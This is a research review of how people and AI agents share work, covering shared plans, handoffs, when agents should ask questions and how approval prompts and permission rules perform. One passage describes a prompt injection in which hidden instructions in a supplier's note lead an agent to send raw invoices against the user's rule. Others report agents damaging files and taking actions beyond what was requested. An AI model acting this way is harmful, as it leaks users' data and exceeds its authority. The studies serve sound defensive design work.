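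In Cocoa, a researcher highlights a question in their project notes and calls the agent, which offers several plans. The plan they choose becomes an editable list of steps inside the document, and a switch on each step assigns it to the researcher or the agent. For example, the agent might search for papers and the researcher might pick the most important ones. Cocoa pauses at each of the researcher's steps and highlights it.

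Cocoa also lets users change the plan after work has begun. They can run one step at a time, open the agent's output, delete an irrelevant paper or add a missing one, and then continue from the corrected list. If later steps no longer make sense after an edit, Cocoa replaces them. Some users wanted to keep the old steps for reference, which suggests that a shared plan needs a history.

How people divide work with an agent also changes with experience. In a lab session, most of Cocoa's users assigned every step to the agent, partly out of curiosity and partly because time was short. Seven of them then used it for a week on their own projects and kept more steps for themselves, including close reading, developing arguments and working out the central idea. A product that learned users' preferences from the first session would therefore have given the agent steps that these users later chose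 to do themselves.

### Working in parallel and reporting blockers

Once each step has an owner, the user and the agent can work at the same time, but each needs to know what the other has changed. A person can see a shared document change on the screen, but the software has to notify the agent of changes. *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) presents a test environment built around such notifications. Both parties can edit a shared workspace, such as a travel plan or a data notebook, and each can also have private areas, such as a search window.

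The system notifies both parties when the shared workspace changes or when nothing has happened for a set time. When there is a new message or a change in a private area, it notifies only the party concerned. The agent can respond by acting, sending a message or waiting, and neither party has to wait for a turn.

Shao and colleagues tested this arrangement against a version in which the same agent and the user had to take turns. Of the 20 professional travel planners and 20 data analysts who took part, 70% of each group preferred working without turns. In the main study, users chose to change the workspace directly in 21% to 32% of their actions, which an interface with only a message box would not have allowed. Most of their other actions were messages.

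When the agent gets stuck during parallel work, it should report which step has stopped, what it has tried, what it needs, and which other steps it can continue in the meantime. One of the professionals wanted the agent to ask for help with an error while carrying on with its work.

In Magentic-UI, the Orchestrator can assign steps to the user as well as to other agents. It is instructed to try the other agents first and turn to the user only if it is stuck or the request needs clarifying. This works for a CAPTCHA, a test designed to keep software out, because the agent's failure is obvious, but less well for vague requests, where the agent can finish without noticing that it has guessed wrong. Several people who tried Magentic-UI wanted it to ask more questions about such tasks. How to weigh the burden of a question against the harm of a mistake is mainly a level 3 problem.

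### Taking over and handing back

A user of Magentic-UI can take over by clicking in the agent's browser, which the interface displays beside the conversation. They get control immediately, along with a notice to tell the agent about any changes. They hand control back by sending a message.

Being able to take over from an agent helps only if users realise when they need to. For *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight people who had used commercial agents for several tasks. Six said they were still unsure when to check, even though they could take control. Reading the agent's trace doesn't always help. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found that Magentic-UI's users missed small but important errors.

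A handoff has to transfer information about the task as well as control of the mouse. Suppose an agent is booking a seat on a shuttle bus and the user takes over. The user needs to know which step the agent had reached, why it stopped and whether anything is half finished, such as a form with the dates filled in but no payment made. When the user hands back control, the agent needs a record of what they changed, whether the step is complete and, for some changes, the reason. If the user picked an aisle seat because they always want one, the agent should do the same next time, but not if they picked it because the window seats had sold out.

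The agent can make mistakes if the user changes the environment while it is paused, because it resumes with an outdated record. If the user has already confirmed the booking, the agent may book a second seat. If the user has removed duplicate rows from a dataset, the agent may continue with totals it calculated earlier. It may also treat the user's change as an error and reverse it. A fresh screenshot would show that a seat has changed, but perhaps not that the user has signed in to a different account or moved a file the agent will need later.

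Magentic-UI relies on users to report what they did, which busy people will sometimes forget to do. It also saves the agents' internal state so that they can resume an interrupted session, but restoring that state doesn't reverse changes in the outside world. Automatic notifications like those in Collaborative Gym are more dependable, but they cover only the shared workspace and would miss a user's phone call to the shuttle company. After a handback, the agent should therefore compare its record with the environment before acting, and ask about any difference it can't explain.

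Telling the agent about a change isn't always enough. Three of the 12 people who tried Magentic-UI were disappointed that it did not incorporate their changes to the plan. Four wanted to correct a finished step and rerun the work from there, which Cocoa allows.

### How well shared work performs

Feng, Pu and colleagues tested Cocoa with 16 researchers, who worked on questions from their own projects, once with Cocoa and once with a chat window connected to the same agent. Participants found Cocoa easier to steer, with a median rating of 4 out of 5 against 3 for chat, and about as easy to use. With Cocoa, they spent a third of the session inspecting output, compared with more than half with chat, and they spent more time improving it. They did not rate the results as significantly more useful. The chat version had no editable plan, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of having a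 plan from the benefit of changing it halfway through.

Mozannar and colleagues measured accuracy, but with a language model playing the user. Magentic-UI by itself correctly answered 30.3% of 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing and work with files. Accuracy rose to 51.9% when the simulated user had extra information, including a human-written plan for each question. The agent asked for help on only 10% of the questions, so a little help appears to have raised accuracy a lot. However, the simulated user also supplied the final answer to 18% of the questions because the agent had not produced one, which may explain some of the gain.

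In another test, the simulated user had no extra information but ran on a stronger model, o4-mini, while the agents ran on GPT-4o. Accuracy was 42.6%. Magentic-UI scored 42.5% when all its agents ran on o4-mini with no help. The second score comes from a different set of GAIA questions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the simulated user and the agents together did no better than the stronger model alone.

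Collaboration did better in tests with real people. In Shao and colleagues' Collaborative Gym study, 99 people completed 150 sessions with an agent running on GPT-4o. Users then compared the joint result with what a fully autonomous agent had produced from the same request. They preferred the joint result 86% of the time for travel planning, 74% for data analysis and 66% for writing the "related work" section of a research paper. These tasks favor collaboration because a good answer depends partly on the user's tastes, and the autonomous agent had no chance to ask about them. The study also didn't include people working alone, so it can't show that the team did better than both the person and the agent would have done separately.

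Even so, the agents communicated poorly. Three of the authors examined the sessions and found communication failures in 65% of them, such as agents starting work without telling the user, not saying they had finished, or giving inadequate summaries. In 40% of the sessions, the agent lost track of the situation, for instance by repeating a question or ignoring earlier feedback.

Experiments with simulated users show how such failures can hurt results. The agents had 30 steps to deliver a result, and collaboration used some of them. On travel planning, an autonomous GPT-4o agent delivered a plan 87% of the time, with an average quality of 0.59 out of 1. The best collaborative version's plans averaged 0.67, but it delivered one only 74% of the time. If undelivered plans count as zero, the autonomous agent scores slightly higher, at 0.52 against 0.49. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the collaborative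 agent scored higher on the same measure, at 0.64 against 0.57. But this gain depended on an extra stage in which the agent first decided whether to act, send a message or wait. Without it, the collaborative Claude agent delivered far fewer plans and scored only 0.44.

These models are now old, and newer ones should lose track of a conversation less often. But even a better model can't account for a phone call or a preference that nobody has mentioned.

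### When the user's involvement makes things worse

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) varied the user's involvement in planning and execution separately, giving four conditions. The agent's plan was either fixed or editable by the user. Then either the agent carried out the plan automatically, or the user checked every action and could give feedback or specify a different one. After exclusions, the analysis covered 248 people recruited online. Each worked through six everyday tasks in a simulated environment with an agent running on GPT-3.5. The table shows how often the outcome was correct.

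| Planning | Execution | Setting alarms | Planning a trip | Average of all six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | Agent alone | 95% | 6% | 54% |
| Agent alone | User involved | 89% | 23% | 53% |
| User involved | Agent alone | 75% | 3% | 47% |
| User involved | User involved | 82% | 22% | 56% |

The averages do not differ significantly, but the effects on individual tasks went in opposite directions. The agent's plan for the alarms was already correct, and letting users edit it led to worse results. The plan for the trip was also correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, and users who checked each action sometimes caught this. In a currency task, the plan put two transactions in one step, although the agent could carry out only one action per step. Nobody succeeded without editing that plan, and only 10% to 13% of those who could edit it got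 the right outcome.

He and colleagues also asked participants whether they trusted the plan. They counted trust as calibrated if a person trusted a fully correct plan or distrusted a flawed one. Only about half of the judgements were calibrated in any condition, and involving users in planning did not improve calibration. On the three tasks with flawed plans, most people trusted the plan whether or not they could edit it. Involvement also made the work more demanding and frustrating.

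Some of the harm may come from the format, because users had to learn unfamiliar rules about numbering and splitting steps. Crowd workers planning somebody else's trip also had less reason to check the details than a real traveller would. Still, designers should not assume that letting users edit a plan improves it. The interface should check an edited plan before running it, as Cocoa does when it looks for later steps that no longer fit, and it should highlight the steps most likely to need correction.

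### Teams compared with the better party alone

People often justify collaboration by claiming that a person and an AI system together will outperform either alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested this claim by pooling 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples.

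The combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever party was better by itself (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). If performance were all that mattered, it would have been better on average to let the stronger party work alone.

People and AI together outperformed either alone when people were better at the task (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one of the experiments, people identified birds in photographs with 81% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 90%. In the same experiment, people detected fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to overrule the AI, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI at the wrong times.

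The type of task mattered too. Combinations showed a loss on tasks that involved choosing among fixed options (g = −0.27) and a small gain on tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images (g = 0.19). The gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant.

This evidence has limited bearing on level 2. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, the AI offered advice and a person made the final decision, which is closer to level 1. Only three experiments assigned separate subtasks to people and AI in advance, and their combined result was positive (g = 0.22) but far from conclusive. The analysis also left out tasks that one party couldn't do alone, such as those where an agent needs the user's password and so can't be compared with the same agent working by itself.

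Stronger AI has not reversed the overall pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to search for and analyse experiments on generative AI. It included 420 papers, nearly all absent from the earlier review. Human-AI combinations again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments did not measure the AI alone. *AutoAnalysis* covers only peer-reviewed papers, so it lags behind the latest models.

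The newer review found that dividing the work between people and AI was associated with better results. This fits level 2, in which each party takes the steps it is better suited to, but the finding is a correlation across very different experiments. As agents improve, there will be fewer steps that users do better than the agent. The best reasons to give a user a step will increasingly be that they know something the agent doesn't, that the outcome depends on their taste, or that they want to do it themselves.

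### Learning as a reason for low autonomy

Someone who wants to learn may prefer to do the work even when the agent would do it better. Feng and colleagues give this as a reason for choosing level 1 or 2, citing a person practising a language, who gains little if the AI translates everything. Wanting to learn is a separate concern from the loss of skill among people who already know a job and hand it over to agents. A level 2 agent should also divide the work differently for learners, giving them the steps they need to practise, which are often the ones they do worst.

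The nine doctoral students whom Feng, Pu and colleagues interviewed before building Cocoa similarly wanted help with finding and understanding papers but preferred to do the higher-level reasoning themselves. One said that ideas came from tinkering with the material. However, none of the studies of shared work described above tested whether users learned more, and Vaccaro and colleagues say their 2026 estimates do not show how collaboration affects learning or the retention of skills.

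A low level of autonomy doesn't guarantee that the user gets practice either. An assistant that completes every line for a student learning Python is at level 1, but it does most of the exercise. Another assistant at the same level could wait until the student has tried the line, then offer a hint, and give the full answer only if asked.

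## Level 3: when an agent should consult its user

At level 3 the agent does nearly all the work, and the user mostly comments and answers its questions. Each question takes some of the user's attention, but an agent that doesn't ask when it should can spend hours working in the wrong direction. The agent therefore needs a way to decide which questions are worth asking, and the interface has to make them easy to answer.

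### Consultation and permission

An agent consults its user when it asks for knowledge, a preference or direction. For example, a research agent might ask which areas of the literature deserve deeper reading and use the answer to decide what to do next. When an agent asks for permission, it has already chosen an action, and the user only has to allow or refuse it.

An agent can need the user's permission without needing more information from them, or the reverse. For example, it may know exactly which file to delete but still need permission to delete it. It may also be free to write a report in any format but not know which one the user would like.

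*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) shows why the difference matters for an interface. In one of its tests, agents work with simulated tools and can stop to ask the user a question. Pochampally answered 227 of these questions with the same sentence, telling the agent to go ahead. A plain yes fully answered 120 of them, and the agent then took the action 97.5% of the time. The other 107 needed more than a yes because they offered a choice of actions, concerned when to act, or sought both approval and a missing fact. After the same reply, the agent acted on 65% of the questions that offered a choice and 33% of those about timing. A prompt with only "allow" and "refuse" buttons would have been the wrong interface for nearly half of the 227 questions.

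Feng and colleagues treat a missing password, which only the user can supply, as a blocker. Agents at levels 2, 3 and 4 all report blockers. Unlike a level 4 agent, a level 3 agent also asks about things it could decide by itself, because the user's answer is likely to be better.

### Forms of consultation

The simplest form of consultation is to ask questions before the work starts, which should cover what the agent can't find out for itself. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate phones, distinguishes between missing details that an agent could infer from the user's history and those that only the user knows. For coding agents, *RealSWE* (2026) recommends that if the request is to fix a bug, the agent ask what the software should do, and if the request is for a new feature, it ask why the user wants the change. Users also differ in how they like to be asked. *Why Bother Me Again?*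 (2026), which tests whether agents remember such preferences, includes users who want to be asked for only one missing fact at a time.

Once work has begun, the agent may find several reasonable approaches and ask the user to choose. Suppose the research agent can measure the effect of AI on jobs from company surveys or from government employment data. The interface should show what each choice would mean for the report, since the names of the datasets won't help most users decide. For example, it could show that the surveys are more recent but cover fewer workers. It should also show which approach the agent will take if the user doesn't answer.

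When an agent writes its findings in a document as it works, the user can give direction by commenting on particular passages, without waiting for the agent to ask a question. Because the agent keeps working, a comment may arrive after it has written several more sections that build on the passage. The interface therefore needs to show whether the agent has read each comment, what it changed in response, and which later passages the change affects.

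For larger changes, the user can pause the agent and ask it to revise an earlier step and rerun the later ones. Feng and colleagues leave open how an agent should handle a request that sets off a cascade of other changes. Before the user commits to such a change, the agent should at least list the steps it would have to redo and roughly how long they would take.

An agent can sometimes state an assumption instead of asking a question. *AgentHabit* (2026) classifies how agents respond to missing information: they may ask and wait, ask while carrying on, carry on with flagged assumptions, carry on with unflagged ones, or silently leave out the part that depends on the missing fact. A flagged assumption works well if the user will see it in time and can easily correct it, which is unlikely if it appears on page 12 of a finished report.

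All of these forms depend on the agent knowing what its user can help with. For example, an economist can judge whether a dataset is reliable, but a student may not be able to. Feng and colleagues expect that a level 3 agent may need a "training period" with each user, and that the agent will have more to learn than the user.

### Horvitz's rule

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) gives a rule for choosing between doing nothing, asking the user and acting. Its example is LookOut, a program that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. A text classifier, initially trained on about 1,000 messages, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on that probability, LookOut stayed quiet, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

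Let p be the probability that the user wants the action. Acting has one value if the user wants it and another if they don't, so its expected value is:

p × (value of acting if wanted) + (1 − p) × (value of acting if unwanted)

The same formula works for asking and for doing nothing. Each option plots as a straight line against p, and the agent should choose the option whose line is highest at its current estimate of p. It should change its behavior at the thresholds where the highest lines cross.

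Suppose that doing nothing is worth 0 either way. Acting is worth 1 if wanted and −4 if not. Asking is worth 0.8 if wanted, a little less than acting because the user has to reply, and −0.1 if not, because the question was a nuisance. (These numbers are illustrative and don't come from Horvitz.) The expected values are then:

- Doing nothing: 0
- Asking: 0.8p − 0.1(1 − p) = 0.9p − 0.1
- Acting: p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4

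Asking is better than doing nothing when 0.9p > 0.1, which means p is above about 0.11. Acting is better than asking when 5p − 4 > 0.9p − 0.1, which means p is above about 0.95. The agent should ask when p is between these values, so even an agent that is 90% sure should check.

If the user can easily undo the action, the loss from an unwanted action might be only 0.5. Acting is then worth 1.5p − 0.5, which is better than asking when p exceeds about 0.67. The lower threshold stays the same.

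| Probability that the user wants the action | Asking | Acting, if a mistake costs 4 | Acting, if a mistake costs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.01 | −3.50 | −0.35 |
| 0.50 | 0.35 | −1.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

At a probability of 0.90, whether the agent should ask depends only on how reversible the action is. If the penalty for a mistake is below 0.125, asking is never the best option, whatever the probability. Developers can therefore reduce the number of questions by making actions easier to undo, without improving the agent's guesses.

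Models do respond to reversibility, but to different degrees. Pochampally paired scenarios in which the agent's action could be undone with scenarios in which it couldn't, such as moving a file to the trash and deleting it permanently. Ten models acted less often when the action was irreversible, with drops of 17 to 63 percentage points. Some of the pairs also differed in other ways, so reversibility may not explain the whole drop.

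The thresholds also depend on the user's situation. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for acting. Doing nothing is worse when the user is in a hurry and does want help. If the harm from failing to help in that case is 1, the agent in the example should start asking at a probability of about 0.05.

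LookOut sometimes avoided the choice by doing less. If it couldn't tell which day a message referred to, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user. A research agent could similarly download both datasets while it waits for the user to choose which one to analyse.

The agent also needs a good estimate of p, because an overconfident agent can follow Horvitz's rule perfectly and still ask too rarely. Suppose it is 97% confident when the true probability is 85%. In the costly case, it will act, which is worth 0.25 on average, when asking would have been worth about 0.67.

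### Choosing which question to ask

LookOut had only one thing to ask about, but an agent planning a trip could ask about the budget, airline, departure time or hotel. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard idea from decision theory to choose which question to ask, if any. The value of a question is the expected value of the agent's best decision after hearing the answer, minus the value of its best decision now. The agent asks the question with the highest value if that value outweighs the burden of asking, and otherwise goes ahead without asking.

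In the costly example above, an agent with p = 0.9 can expect 0.5 from acting now. If it knew the answer for certain, it would act only when the user wanted it to and could expect 0.9. Knowing the answer therefore adds 0.4, which is more than the 0.19 that asking loses on average, so the agent should ask.

This method has an advantage over telling an agent to ask whenever its confidence is low, because it avoids questions whose answers wouldn't change what the agent does. The agent may have no idea whether the user likes window seats, but it has no reason to ask if only aisle seats are left.

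Dong and colleagues tested the method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping, using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. However, the method relies on the model's own probability estimates, so it inherits any overconfidence in them. It also considered only questions with a fixed set of answers, so it suits a choice between flights better than an open question about what the user wants from a report.

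### When to pause during a long task

Horvitz's rule covers one decision at a time. In a long task, an early mistake can spoil every later step, so the agent must also decide how far to go before the user checks its work. Zhou and colleagues studied these checkpoints. At a checkpoint, the user starts by judging work the agent has already done. The checkpoint becomes a consultation when the user explains what they wanted instead.

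Zhou and colleagues watched each of their eight participants supervise agents on five tasks before interviewing them. They saw the participants repeat a cycle, which the paper calls confirm, diagnose, correct and redo. The user checks whether the result is right. If it isn't, they go back through the steps to find the earliest error, tell the agent how to fix it, and wait while it redoes everything from that step onwards.

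Their model chooses checkpoints that minimise the expected time this cycle takes. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i, and the next checkpoint comes after step j. Let T(i, j) be the expected time from there to the end of the task, and let B(j) be the lowest expected time from a verified step j to the end. Then:

T(i, j) = time to confirm step j
+ P(no error by step j) × B(j)
+ the sum, over each step m from i + 1 to j, of P(first error is at m) × [time to diagnose steps i + 1 to m + time to correct m + time to redo steps m to j + B(m − 1)]

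If the work is right, the user continues from step j. If the earliest error is at step m, the user bears the burden of diagnosing it, correcting it and redoing the work, and only the steps before m count as verified. The formula is recursive because the burden of one checkpoint depends on the best choice of later ones.

The program finds the best schedule by working backwards from the end of the task. The user always checks the finished task, so when one step is left there is only one possible checkpoint. With two steps left, the program uses that result to compare checking after the next step as well as at the end with checking only at the end. It continues back to the start, recording the best next checkpoint for each position. If the plan changes after a correction, it repeats the search for the remaining steps.

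A four-step task shows how much reliability matters. For simplicity, the example assumes that every step has the same chance of success, and that each confirmation, each inspection of a step and each redone step takes one unit of time. It leaves out the agent's first run through the steps. It also leaves out the time to explain a correction, which Zhou and colleagues drop from the search too because it doesn't affect where the checkpoints go.

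| Success per step | Chance of no error | Expected time with one check at the end | Expected time with another check after step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 52% | 4.99 | 4.72 |
| 0.99 | 96% | 1.24 | 2.15 |

When the agent's reliability is 0.85, the extra check is barely worthwhile. At 0.99, it adds almost a full unit of time, because the user nearly always confirms work that was already right. The unnecessary check at 0.99 wastes more time than the useful one at 0.85 saves.

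### Testing the checkpoints

Zhou and colleagues tested their schedules with 48 people, who supervised agents as they shopped online, edited images and played the cooking game Overcooked. Each person did each kind of task twice, once with intermediate checks and once with a single check at the end. The agents were simulations that ran at a fixed speed and made planted errors copied from the failures of real agents.

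Intermediate checks reduced the average time from 265 to 229 seconds (13.54%), and 39 of the 48 participants (81%) preferred them. The checks reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but increased the time by 4.5% when the error came late.

The average saving probably overstates what users would gain in practice, because the two methods were compared only on trials that contained an error. Each participant also had one trial without an error, and when the agent makes no mistakes, extra checks only take time. The model also counts the time the agent spends redoing steps as the user's time, which was fair in the experiment because participants had nothing else to do. Someone who does other work in the meantime loses less from redone steps and more from each interruption, so they would want fewer checks.

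The accuracy figures behind the study are also out of date. Zhou and colleagues cite success rates of about 30% on multi-step benchmarks, and they gave their simulated agents success rates of 87.5% to 93% per step, so only about a third of whole tasks would succeed. Today's agents are much more reliable. In their simulation of a 16-step task, the best schedule had a check after nearly every step when 70% of steps succeeded, but only one check, at the end, when 99% did. But agents also take on much longer tasks now. With 99% success per step, an agent would complete 300 steps without an error only about 5% of the time. Better agents may therefore need fewer checks per step but still need some.

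The model assumes that every result is clearly right or wrong. One agent in the earlier observations chose a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport links, and people found it hard to say whether this was an error. Asking the user at a checkpoint whether that booking is correct puts them in an awkward position. The agent could instead consult the user before booking anything, by asking whether they would pay more for a better location. That question would be easier to answer and more useful.

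It also assumes that users notice errors when asked to check, but in 5 of the 40 observed trials, people failed to identify an error. Two of these trials involved hotel bookings. In the other three, people playing Overcooked saw that something had gone wrong but missed the original mistake because they expected the agent to correct itself. Another reason to doubt the assumption is that most people in He and colleagues' experiment on editable plans trusted flawed plans.

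A missed error does more damage in this model than its frequency suggests, because once the user confirms a step, the model treats all earlier steps as correct and never sends the user back to them. If the user confirms a trip with the wrong dates, they may later search only the steps after that checkpoint and find nothing wrong. A safer interface would let users reopen confirmed steps and show the facts to check, such as the dates and the price, beside the user's original request.

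### Whether models know when to ask

These methods assume that the agent can tell when it is missing something. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* with 300 programming and database tasks. They built three to five gaps into each task, such as a missing value, an ambiguous requirement or contradictory instructions. The agents could ask a simulated person, who answered only questions about the gaps.

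When given all the information, four leading models of early 2026 solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks within three attempts. When they had to work out what to ask, the best model solved about 39% of the database tasks, and the best result on the programming tasks was about 10%. The scoring makes the drop look especially steep, because an agent must resolve every gap in the information to pass. An agent with an 80% chance of resolving each gap would still fail most tasks with four gaps.

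Trinh and colleagues measured the share of gaps that an agent resolved by asking (recall) and the share of its questions that were relevant to a gap (precision). On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had a recall of 61% and GPT-5.3-Codex only 14%, although just over half of each model's questions were relevant. GPT-5.3-Codex therefore needed to ask more often, and both models needed to ask more relevant questions.

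Asking everything at the start would not have worked, because most gaps became visible only during the work. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read the task but not explore the database, its recall fell from 61% to 11%.

An agent can also ask too late for the answer to help. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed information from tasks and supplied it at different points in the agent's work. On one set of short tasks, agents that never learned the missing goal succeeded at least once in three attempts 40% of the time. Their success rate rose to 78% if they learned the goal a tenth of the way through, close to the 80% with full instructions. It was only 50% if they learned it 30% of the way through, and by 70% the information no longer helped. Missing details about which data to use lost their value more gradually.

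The exact timings don't carry over to every kind of work. On a set of code-repair tasks, success still rose from 46% to 71% even when the agent learned the goal 90% of the way through. Some of the groups were also small. Together, the two studies still support having an agent settle what the user wants to achieve before it does much work, and then ask about details as they come up.

Asking the user more questions doesn't always help an agent complete its task. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 74 tasks. When simulated users put the tasks in their own words, often leaving out requirements, average task completion fell from 0.69 to 0.44. Only 24% of the agents' 609 questions were about a requirement the user had omitted, and forcing GPT-6 Astra to ask a question was not enough to make up the loss. In 60%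 of the cases that lost points, the agent acted on what the user asked for but did it incorrectly, which no question would have fixed.

An agent that recognises it should ask a question may also fail to ask it. Pochampally showed ten models a proposed action and asked whether to go ahead, then gave them the same scenarios as tasks to carry out with tools. Every model asked the user less often when carrying out the tasks. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked in 47.5% of its judgements but only 4.2% of its tasks. The two tests differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear, but developers shouldn't rely on a model's answers about hypothetical cases to predict when it will consult a user.

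Training may be part of the explanation. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) points out that developers train language models mainly to answer questions, not to recognise when they need to ask one. But when Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model with rewards for asking relevant questions and resolving gaps, it became better at asking questions and completing tasks. The improvement carried over between programming and database work.

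Developers can also tell agents when to ask. Pochampally gave three models written rules for when to act and when to check with the user, and the models chose correctly at least 97% of the time. These rules were about permission, but a level 3 interface could let users write similar ones for consultation, such as "ask me before leaving out a dataset". Written rules cover only decisions that somebody has foreseen, so the agent would still have to notice when other decisions need the user's input.

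## Level 4: when an agent asks for approval

At level 4, the user is mostly busy with something else, and the agent comes back only when it can't or shouldn't continue alone. Approving an action the agent has chosen takes one click, which is convenient but also makes it easy for the user to approve the action without evaluating it.

### Three occasions for stopping

Feng and colleagues list three reasons for a level 4 agent to contact its user: a failure it can't get past, a missing credential, and an action with serious consequences. They call all three blockers, but the user has a different job in each case.

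If a data-analysis program crashes on every attempt, "Allow" and "refuse" buttons are useless because there is nothing to approve. The user needs to see what the agent has tried and what it could do instead, such as using another program or leaving the analysis out.

A request for a credential, such as a password or an access key, can look minor and yet grant more than any other request. Permission to send an email covers one email, but an agent with the account's password can send any number unless something else restrains it. The prompt should therefore state what the credential opens, how long the agent will keep it and how the user can withdraw it. Withdrawal isn't always possible. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. It found no way in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, to revoke a session's access to a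 folder short of uninstalling the app.

Only actions with serious consequences call for approval in the strict sense. Deciding which actions those are is difficult, and Feng and colleagues leave the question open. An agent that decides for itself may miss some, so products usually rely on rules or a separate check.

### Prompts and standing rules

The simplest pattern is a prompt before each action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent products and found that 15 paused for approval in some form. Most of these asked about one command or call at a time, and many showed the user little more than the raw text of that command or call.

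The raw text of an action often doesn't show what it will do. A command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, including some of the 80, the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action.

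Standing rules reduce the number of prompts by settling in advance what the agent may always do, what it may never do and what it must ask about. Users often create these rules in the middle of a task, by clicking "always allow" on a prompt. Wang and colleagues point out that each click permanently widens what the agent may do, and that few products show users how far it has widened. Users may also click without much thought. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and concluded that repeated approval can be a sign of fatigue. A product that turns ten quick approvals into a rule may therefore make permanent a choice that the user made out of fatigue.

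People also find it hard to commit to rules. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a preregistered experiment in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant. It took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or refused each action. Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

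The first group blocked 60% of the excessive actions, and the group with rules blocked only 40%. People chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, so few of the rules settled anything in advance. When the assistant asked, the group with rules approved 67% of the excessive actions they saw, compared with 40% in the first group. These approval rates are only roughly comparable, because people who had chosen "never" didn't see those prompts. Some approvals may also have been sensible, since a traveller might be glad of a lounge pass they hadn't requested. Still, the experiment doesn't support the idea that people protect themselves better when they write the rules.

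### Previews of effects

A preview shows the user what an action will change. For a single edit, this can be a comparison of the old and new text. A useful preview is harder to make when the danger comes from several steps together. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and some steps later it asks to send this file to the auditor. The user has already approved the recipient and the tool, and the file has an ordinary name, so nothing in the approval prompt shows that sending it would break the user's instruction.

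Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the reviewer saw | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact tool, file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
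| These details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

With better approval prompts, people approved forbidden requests less than half as often, but took about twice as long to make each decision. Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The further gain from stating the combined effect could be due to chance.

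A preview also has to be accurate. The statements of effect in this experiment were always accurate, but the software that Hossain and colleagues built to produce them detected 89% of violations in a separate test. A reviewer who has learned to rely on such statements may be worse off when one is missing.

### Batched review

Users can also let the agent work and then review all its changes at once. Programmers do this when they accept or reject a set of code changes that an agent submits. The reviewer makes one decision instead of dozens and can see how the changes fit together. But this works only for changes that can wait for review, and the reviewer sees only what the agent left in the files. If the agent read a password or sent data elsewhere, the finished code may not show it.

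Developers who carefully review an agent's code may still approve its actions without checking them closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, so approval prompts may give less protection to people who delegate more. Developers who compared old and new code line by line were more careful about several risky types of action, such as running destructive commands. Having something concrete to inspect may make people more careful, or careful people may be more likely to do both.

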